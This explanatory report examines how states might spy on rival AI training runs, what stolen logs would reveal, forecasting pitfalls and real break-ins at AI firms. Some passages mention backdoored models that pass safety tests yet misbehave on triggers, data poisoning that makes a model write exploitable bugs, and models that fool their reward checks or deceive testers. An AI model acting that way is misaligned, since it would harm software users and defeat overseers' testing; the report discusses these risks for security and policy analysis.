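# Spying on rival AI training runs and its effect on the arms race

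## What a training run produces and what a rival state would want from it

In a training run, a developer uses data to adjust the parameters of an AI model, a process that takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The records the developer keeps during the run are some of the best evidence of how capable the next model will be, and they exist well before anyone outside the company can try it. Foreign intelligence services therefore have reason to want them, especially those of the United States and China, whose governments both treat leadership in AI as a source of national power.

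There is no publicly known case in which a state read a rival's live training records and acted on what it found. Predictions of what would happen therefore have to rest on indirect evidence: break-ins with other targets, cases where AI news moved governments and markets, older intelligence contests, formal models and hypothetical scenarios. These sources vary considerably in how much they can prove.

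### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages that often overlap. They begin by collecting text, code and images from across the internet. They then filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and try to balance topics and languages.

Pre-training comes next. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight or parameter. A frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) can have a trillion of them. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did follow would have received a higher probability.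 Repeating this over trillions of tokens occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

Loss is the measure of how badly the model predicts. For a text of N tokens the usual formula is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that manages only a quarter has a loss of 1.39, so lower is better. The loss usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, with enough regularity that researchers have fitted scaling formulas to it.

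Compute is the amount of calculation that training uses. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation on decimal numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and, much more speculatively, 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

Chips fail often in a cluster of that size, so developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and restart from the latest one after a fault. They also test the checkpoints to see which abilities have appeared. Each checkpoint is a working but unfinished model.

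Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something useful. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic check or a human judgment rewards the good attempts. For a programming task, the check may be whether the code passes its tests. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. A spy who watched only the pre-training loss would therefore now miss the stage where these companies spend far more of their compute. In reinforcement learning, the most informative number is the share of tasks the model solves.

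Developers alternate between post-training and internal tests until they are satisfied with the results. Then they may use the model within the company, sell access to it, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Release can come months after the model first works, and some models may never reach the public.

### Four things a spy could take

The weights are the most obvious thing for a rival state to steal. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, they would fill a file of roughly two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Anyone who copies that file and has suitable chips can run the model at once and train it further. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how it was built, unless the developer trained it on internal documents, in which case the thief could get secrets by asking the model.

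Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen model is useful immediately, but a stolen method can be used in every model its new owner trains afterwards, provided the owner has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The need for chips matters for China because the United States has roughly 16 times its AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

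Training metrics are the numbers that a developer records during a run, such as loss, test scores, speed and hardware failures. As a class, they are the smallest thing to copy. A log with a hundred measurements at each of 100,000 steps, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes, one fifty-thousandth of the two-terabyte weight file above. The part that would interest a head of government might fit into one sentence about what the newest checkpoint can do. Some algorithmic secrets are nearly as compact, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. Others run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

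Training metrics are close to useless for imitation. A rival who learns that a run has reached a certain loss, or that a checkpoint solves 80% of a set of hard programming problems, still has neither the model nor the method for training it. The rival does gain warning, perhaps months of it, that a more capable system is coming. Governments have reason to value that. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, from June 2026, described much of the American argument over Chinese AI as worry about being surprised later, more than about what Chinese models could do at the time. But metrics quickly become outdated. A reading from March is a poor guide to a run that continued until May, so a state that wants warning needs lasting access, while a thief who wants the weights needs to succeed only once.

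The remaining target is the developer's plans and messages, which can show what it intends to do. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that it did not plan to release the model for months. A spy could have learned of the model's ability from test scores, but not whether OpenAI meant to sell it, keep it for its own research, or offer it to the military. OpenAI announced the model and the delay itself. A developer with more to hide would not, and its plans can change in an afternoon without any change in the metrics.

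Writers on AI security have tended to concentrate on model weights and algorithmic secrets, which help a thief run or build a model. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* lists these as the key assets to protect, and the *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI race scenario AI 2027, rates laboratories separately on how well they guard each. This focus suits the fear that a rival will catch up, but it overlooks a rival that mainly fears being caught unprepared. Such a rival would get more from a month of test scores than from last year's weights.

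### Collection and sabotage

Collection means copying information without changing the run, while sabotage means corrupting or stopping it. Security engineers class collection as a loss of confidentiality and sabotage as a loss of integrity or availability. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats theft and infrastructure sabotage as different categories of hostile act that may call for different responses.

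A laboratory that has just found an intruder would find it much harder to tell theft from sabotage. Saboteurs would get in the same way as thieves, as AI Frontiers points out, and would differ only in their goals. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 paper on hidden flaws in AI models, opens with a fictional scenario set in late 2028, in which Chinese operatives trick employees of an American company into giving up their credentials and gain persistent access to its internal systems. Later they plant poisoned data in public code repositories, the company's next training run takes it in, and the finished model writes exploitable bugs into American software. If the company had discovered the operation halfway through, it would have seen stolen passwords and a hidden intruder on its network, which is also what an attempt to read training metrics would look like.

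A spy who gains access to an engineer's account may be able to change a training run as well as read it. Collecting metrics also requires a long stay, which would let a saboteur wait for the right moment. A developer who finds nothing wrong with a checkpoint still cannot be sure that it is sound. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 demonstration that a model can pass all its safety tests and still misbehave under specific conditions, and a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough to manipulate a model's output.

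Investigators can resolve some of this ambiguity. An intruder who had only read access to a dashboard could not have sabotaged the run through it, and good system records can show whether anyone altered a file. But these checks take time, and investigators are trying to prove that no sabotage occurred while an expensive run either continues or stands idle.

Identifying the intruder does not show whether the aim is theft or sabotage, because the same service may well do both. Gekker and colleagues judge that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source, though it finds publicly credible proof harder to produce. They add that the United States has not said how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of AI assets. Without a stated policy, officials would have to choose a response during the incident, perhaps before they knew which of the two they were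 facing.

### Where the United States and China stand

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late November 2026 the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives these scores, suggests the lag could grow to nine months as Washington restricts access to chips and American companies make it harder for others to train on their models' outputs.

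Impressions of the race have shifted far more than that. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 model, which CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, placed about eight months behind the American leaders. Both figures can be right, since the first is a gap in score and the second a gap in time.

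In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Within days, however, British and American government testers found that it still trailed the strongest American models on a simulated attack against a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By September, newer models had pushed it from third place to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

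All these comparisons rest on models that outsiders can test. A model still inside a laboratory counts for nothing in them, and the effect on the measured gap is easy to write down. Let G be the gap between release dates for a given level of ability, and let h be the time for which a country's developers hold a finished model back. Then

true gap = G + h(US) − h(China)

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts G at about seven months and adds two to get a true gap of nine months, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. If Chinese developers were instead holding their best model for five months and Americans for two, the same G would give a true gap of four months.

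Some security specialists take that possibility seriously. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models in private. Neither offered evidence of a particular hidden model. The evidence for ChinaTalk's adjustment is better, because American companies have openly described models they were not yet releasing. Anyone can work out G from public releases, but a state would hope to learn the two holding times from a rival's training metrics.

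### From a stolen record to a crisis

Spying on a rival's AI training runs can change the arms race only if several events happen in sequence, and each event raises a separate question.

A state might be able to see inside a rival's training run through a break-in, a recruited employee or measurements from outside the building. These routes would give it very different information. A satellite image of a data center, for example, would not reveal a model's test scores.

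Better information may not change a state's perceived lead much, meaning its belief about how far ahead or behind it is. Qian argues that many in Washington still believe China is catching up, even though measurements consistently show it behind, because anxiety about losing leads them to pick out evidence that confirms this belief. People who already hold views could read a stolen training log selectively too.

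Misreading a rival's training run could cause escalation. A false alarm could push a government to rush its own program, sabotage the rival's, or launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from gaining a future advantage, while a missed threat could leave it unprepared. Spying can do harm even when the reading is correct. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies tend to shrink the leader's lead and increase enmity between competitors, and that enmity makes accidents more likely. But an accurate reading could also ease tensions, since a government that sees its rival's run stalling has less reason to hurry its own.

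## What a stolen training log would and would not show

The companies with the most capable models keep their training logs secret, but several developers of less capable models have published theirs. These published logs are the best guide to what a spy inside a frontier laboratory would find.

### Two published logs

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. It also released the engineers' daily notes on the training run so that other researchers could build on the work, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). The notes fill 114 pages, and many of them describe breakdowns. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and they estimate that at least 70 more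 restarts happened automatically. The team took more than 100 machines out of service during the run.

Several times, the loss rose sharply when it should have been falling. The engineers usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. At one point they switched to a different algorithm for adjusting the weights, saw progress stall, and switched back. They had planned a smooth decline in the learning rate, but the published plot shows many sudden cuts, which they made when they were worried about the run.

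The logs of Olmo 3 are more recent and show a much smoother run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained a family of models and published the logs, the data and every intermediate checkpoint. For the largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, a reader can follow the loss and the learning rate over 5.5 trillion tokens. The paper also gives the processing speed of each chip, the days spent on each stage, and scores on dozens of tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A spy who reached a frontier company's dashboards would probably see the same kinds of numbers for a much larger run.

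### Scale, pace and failure

Outsiders have learned a good deal from the OPT notes. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, concludes that the run was making progress only 52% to 59% of the time, based on its start and end dates, the number and speed of its chips, and its total compute of 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The page also identifies the cloud provider as Microsoft Azure. Meta's engineers had written only "cloud" or "CSP", but their notes are full of Azure terms, and a related logbook has the same software tools with "azure" in their names.

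A spy can work out the compute even if nobody has written it down, because training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. For the largest Olmo 3 model that gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The pace is nearly as easy to recover. Each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second, and the main stage of pre-training used 512 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 chips for 35 days. Without interruptions they would have got through about 6.9 trillion tokens. They managed 5.5 trillion, or 80% of that, so the institute was losing far less time than Meta had in 2021.

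A spy could also roughly estimate the finishing date from the learning rate, since developers usually plan its decline to end with the run. The Olmo team planned to train on 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, so an estimate based on the schedule would have been about three days too late.

Signs of trouble are harder to interpret. Restarts alone mean little. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes hardware faults almost every week on a cluster of only 480 chips, where one broken chip stopped the whole job. Unstable loss is more serious, but experts disagree about how much more. Marin, a project that trains its models in public, had frequent loss spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Some observers told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. After a later spike, labelled the "Bad Spike" in Marin's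 public log, the loss did not return to its earlier level. By step 80,000 the team could no longer control the spikes, and two attempted fixes failed.

A spy who lost access at that point would have reported a failed run. The team then added a step that keeps some of the model's internal numbers within a normal range, and kept the existing weights. The loss recovered within about ten billion tokens, a tiny part of the run, and the spikes disappeared. Across 19 tests, the finished model scored about the same on average as Google's Gemma 3 27B.

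Training failures still seem hard to predict from a log, even with better analysis. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether statistical methods or language models could tell in advance which runs would fail, using 100 that failed and 200 similar ones that did not. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of the failures. A log is therefore poor evidence that a run is about to break down, though it is good evidence once one has. It also cannot show whether the engineers will soon find a fix.

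### How a small error in the loss becomes a large one

An analyst with a stolen loss curve would want to convert it into something a minister can understand, such as how much compute the rival has used or how far behind it is. The best-known tool for this dates from 2022, when *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted a formula to the final losses of many training runs. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model the paper introduced:

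L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from limited data.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens give 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The second run needs 100 times the compute, but its loss is only 0.12 lower. A small error in the loss therefore leads to a very large error in any compute estimate based on it.

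Differences between tokenizers can easily cause such mistakes. A tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens, and developers design their own. Suppose the analyst's formula assumes an average of 4.0 bytes of text per token (a byte is roughly one English letter), while the rival's tokenizer averages 4.4. The rival's model has to predict 10% more text with every token, so a model as good as the first one above has a loss of 1.94 × 1.1, or about 2.13. To get 2.13 from the formula, the analyst has to divide both the parameters and the data by 6.9, which leaves about 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The analyst would then estimate the run's compute at a 47th of the real figure.

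The remedy is to measure loss per byte of text:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts it into bits, and dividing again by the average number of bytes per token removes the effect of the tokenizer. Both models then score 0.70 bits per byte. But the analyst needs to know how many bytes the rival's tokens contain, and the rival's engineers have no reason to put that on a dashboard. Both models must also be tested on the same text, since some kinds of text are easier to predict.

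The same error can make a rival look stronger. If its tokens average 3.9 bytes, the equally good model has a loss of 1.89, and the formula gives more than four times the real compute, which is believable enough to cause alarm. An analyst who also knows the number of chips would notice that the two estimates don't match, though in the 4.4-byte case he might just decide that the rival wastes 98% of its computing power.

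Even with the right tokenizer, the formula is less exact than it looks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found more precise versions of the original coefficients in the 2022 paper's source files. With those, Chinchilla's loss comes out at 1.92 instead of 1.94. Under the rounded formula, a reduction of that size would take about one and a half times the compute. When the replication refitted the formula to the data, the third term's coefficient rose from 410.7 to about 2,085, with a standard error of nearly 1,300. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic bias in another popular method from the 2022 paper. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and applied it to runs with up to 50 times the compute, and the errors grew with the difference in compute.

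Developers can still predict the loss of their own runs quite well. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before starting a run of 10²³ FLOP, and that the run did slightly better. But a developer has earlier runs with the same tokenizer and similar data, which a spy who copied one curve lacks. Zhao and colleagues found that showing a forecaster the full curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%, so a rival's archive of old logs could be more useful to a spy than the log of its current run.

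### From a curve to an ability

Governments care about what a model can do, and loss is only an indirect measure of that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tests and found that performance improved smoothly as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fluctuated, rose suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. The pattern also depended on which text was used to measure loss. On one question-answering test, with loss measured on web text, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner as loss fell than models trained on a collection called C4. With loss measured on computer code, the order reversed.

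*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a more hopeful finding, that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, provided they trained on the same data. A company comparing its own models can often meet that condition, but a Chinese analyst reading an American log, or an American reading a Chinese one, almost certainly cannot. A state could try to reproduce the rival's scaling law with small models of its own, but the same paper shows that this takes a lot of work. The researchers could not see a reliable law when they tried four or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, and it became accurate only at 256.

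Changes in model design can also make token counts misleading. In March 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) introduced a model with a new architecture that matched Olmo 3 on a common test of general knowledge after training on 49% fewer tokens. An analyst who judged the new model by its token count would have underestimated its progress by about half.

Post-training, which now uses more of the leading American companies' compute than pre-training does, has its own curves. Some evidence suggests that pre-training results help predict post-training results. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of five million to one billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to improve them on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of the two stages, pre-training loss predicted well how many puzzles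 a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A language model trained on mathematical text followed a similar pattern. But these models were small and trained with one fixed recipe, and a spy would have to guess whether the rival had changed its recipe.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest public study of how reinforcement learning improves with compute, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, after an amount of compute C, as an S-shaped curve:

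R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. For a model with eight billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the score at 100,000.

A worried government would most want to know the ceiling, but the early part of a curve is almost useless for estimating it. Suppose two runs both start at 20% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 100 units of compute, while the other has a ceiling of 80% and needs 150 units. After ten units both are at about 24%, and no analyst could tell them apart in a noisy log. Shen and colleagues say that most of their own runs were too short to show where the curve would flatten.

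The ceiling can also move. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. They also found that methods that look better with little compute can end up worse with a lot. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts for mathematics were very reliable up to about twice the observed compute, while those for programming and planning were less reliable. Developers often increase compute by much more than that between models. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

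Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing what a spy would have to do. They had 11 language models and several statistical methods predict the rest of 682 real training runs from the first 20% of each. They also gave the language models each run's settings, a description and parts of its code. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 meant it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, barely above the best curve-fitting method at 0.62. On reinforcement-learning curves, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. For runs that volunteers had posted online, often with few measurements, the top score was 0.31, and a spy with patchy access might do no better.

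In one of their smaller experiments, the researchers trained pairs of models that differed by one code change, which took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Predicting that whichever model was ahead at that point would win was correct in 46% of the 36 pairs. Two language models that had read a description of the change picked the winner every time. If that holds for larger runs, a spy could learn more from an engineer's one-line message about next week's plan than from months of measurements.

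### What the numbers leave out

A training log covers one run and leaves out the laboratory's other work. Meta AI says that the experiments before a final run can take ten times the resources of the run itself. People misread DeepSeek's published training cost in 2025 partly because of this gap. A log copied on a model's release day also would not show whether the developer will later extend the run. After releasing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced a stronger model called Olmo 3.1 Think.

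Safety problems may also not appear in a training log. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to write good programs and a model that has learned to fool the automatic check can produce the same reward curve. A spy also can't tell from the loss whether a model would deceive its testers or help someone build a weapon. Developers run separate tests for those behaviors, and a spy with access to the training dashboard may never see the results.

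Test scores can be wrong in ways the developer itself does not notice. Contamination, in which questions from a public test slip into the training data, normally makes a model look better than it is, but it made Marin's model look worse. Questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had got into the data in an unusual format, and when the team tested the model in the standard format, it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team repeated the last stage of training with cleaner data and a better method of shuffling it, and the score rose from 55% to 69%. The model also did poorly on a second mathematics test that the team had no reason to think was contaminated, so an analyst with only the scores could not have told how much of the weakness was real.

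Marin's loss curve contained the same kind of false signal. Late in the run, the loss on training data suddenly shifted and stayed at its new level, as it normally does when a team changes its data, but the loss on separate test text did not move. Nobody had changed anything; the shuffling method had grouped similar documents together.

### Forged and doctored logs

No one has publicly documented a forged training log, but one would not be hard to make. A developer that suspected an intruder could relabel the log of a smaller run, leave an old log where the intruder would find it, or hide which tokenizer it used. It might want to look further ahead than it is, to discourage a rival or impress its own government, or further behind, so that the rival relaxes. Language models that can convincingly continue a real training curve could probably help make a fake one.

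But a forger would have to keep many numbers consistent. The tokens processed must match the number of chips, their speed and the time elapsed, and hardware must fail at a believable rate. The speed must also be physically possible. At 1,960 tokens a second, the chips that trained the largest Olmo 3 model were working at 41% of their theoretical maximum, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Five times that speed, for the same model on the same chips, would require about twice that maximum. A rival can also compare the compute recorded in the log with outside evidence, such as the electricity a data center uses.

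A claimed ability in the log cannot be checked against power use. A model that solves 80% of a set of hard programming problems need not use more power than one that solves 40%, and anyone who can edit the log can change one score to the other. The only reliable test is to run the checkpoint, which requires stealing the weights as well.

A government could therefore put considerable trust in a stolen log as evidence of a run's size and pace, and nearly as much in its record of past breakdowns. It should put much less trust in signs of a coming jump in ability, because such a jump is the hardest thing to forecast from a log and the easiest to fake. Those signs are also the most likely to alarm a head of government. Officials who know that logs can be forged may also dismiss a genuine one that should reassure them.

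## Break-ins and insiders at AI laboratories

Two thefts of internal information from American AI companies are now public in some detail. A hacker got into OpenAI's staff messages in 2023, and a Google engineer copied documents that his job allowed him to read. No report suggests that either took model weights or a live training log. Still, the cases show what a thief could reach and how long it took anyone outside the companies to hear about the thefts.

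### The OpenAI messages and the Google documents

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

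Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI did not think the hacker worked for a foreign government and did not alert the FBI. The judgment about who was behind the break-in therefore rests largely on the company's own view. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI and later wrote the *Situational Awareness* essays, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other states from stealing its secrets.

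The separation between OpenAI's messages and its training systems protected the weights. It would have been less effective at hiding a training run's progress, since engineers discuss their results and plans with each other. Nobody has published what the stolen messages said, so it is impossible to tell whether the hacker learned about such results or plans.

The Google case involved an insider, not a break-in. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he had moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account. TechSpot reports that they covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built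 on graphics processors, and the low-level software that lets large numbers of chips work together. Ding faces up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and ten for each trade secret count, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

These documents would mainly help someone build a training cluster. They could also help an analyst check the speeds recorded in a stolen log.

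Under American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding could therefore be convicted without proof that the Chinese government recruited him or received the documents. He copied files for 11 months, and prosecutors did not indict him until almost a year after he stopped. Tromblay (2025), writing for the think tank ITIF, considers insiders the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage as a whole.

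OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for about 15 months, until a newspaper reported it. If a company found an intruder reading its training metrics today, it might well keep it quiet too, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that this has never happened.

### What the security levels mean

RAND (2024), a study of how thieves might steal model weights, provides the usual scale for rating a laboratory's defenses. It sorts attackers into five categories by skill and resources and pairs each with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A laboratory at a given level should be able to stop attackers in the matching category and those below it.

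| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
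| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The RAND study identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed. An amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have a chance of more than 80%. RAND urged laboratories to keep the weights in a few closely watched places, give fewer people access to them, and set up programs to catch disloyal staff. In May 2024 none of these measures was in wide use.

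RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for the third security level, designed to counter 31 of the more feasible attacks. RAND estimates that a company could put the controls in place within six to 12 months.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below it. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, places frontier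 companies in general at about level 3.

Anthropic's own account is better evidence, because the company had little to gain by admitting weakness. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its protections for model weights are designed to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the protections explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers. Since RAND's third security level includes insiders, a company that leaves out the sophisticated ones could plausibly fall just below it, as the Financial Times reported.

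In the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports, the companies did not dispute the rating. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

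Government help has been slow. In a statement for the Hudson Institute, Feith points out that much of the most sensitive American technology sat in government laboratories and classified programs during the Cold War, while a very large share now belongs to private companies. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

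Higher levels of security are also expensive. Rosen says they would require companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. A company that fears losing the race therefore has a reason to delay these measures. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

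Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes two plans that Anthropic intends to complete before AI can greatly speed up its own research. One is to fund ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. The other is to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by staff. This monitoring should make spies easier to catch, but the logs would also be a valuable target for them, because they would form an unusually complete record of how the company builds its models.

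### Are metrics easier to steal than weights?

RAND's security levels are about protecting model weights, so a laboratory could in principle reach level 3 and still let most of its researchers see the dashboards for its largest training run. There are practical reasons to allow this access. Engineers have to notice when the loss jumps or a machine fails, managers want to know whether the run is on schedule, and automatic tools read the same numbers to raise alarms. A spy could reach the data through any of these people or tools.

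Some of the strongest protections for model weights do not protect small amounts of information. If a laboratory limits outgoing data so tightly that a two-terabyte weight file would take 100 days to leave, a 40-megabyte training log could still leave in less than three minutes. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights does not stop a spy from reading the latest test scores in a meeting and remembering them.

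Many protections apply regardless of what an intruder wants. Anthropic's report lists ten controls, including physical security keys, approved devices, divided networks and central monitoring for unusual activity. These make it harder to take over an employee's account. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work, because the company has redacted its caveats on six of the ten.

Laboratories can also restrict who hears about a project. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited discussion of some models in development to staff admitted to the project. If staff follow such rules, far fewer people may know a run's results than work at the company.

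A spy who monitors training metrics also needs lasting access, which increases the risk of discovery. If the chance of discovery were 3% a week, a spy who watched for 26 weeks would have only a 45% chance of going undetected (0.97²⁶ ≈ 0.45). The true weekly risk is unknown, but even a low one adds up over a long training run.

An incident at Anthropic points to a third route, which requires neither the log nor the weights. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted the company that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had used a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to several models for about two weeks, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The contractors took no weights and did not enter the company's core networks.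 Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Nothing suggests that these contractors were spies. But a spy with the same key could have tested the model on hard problems directly, without having to guess its abilities from a loss curve or trust a score that someone might have forged. For a government that mainly wants warning, two weeks of such access could be more useful than a complete training log. However, this works only once the model is running well enough for others to use, which may be months after the first revealing results appear in the metrics.

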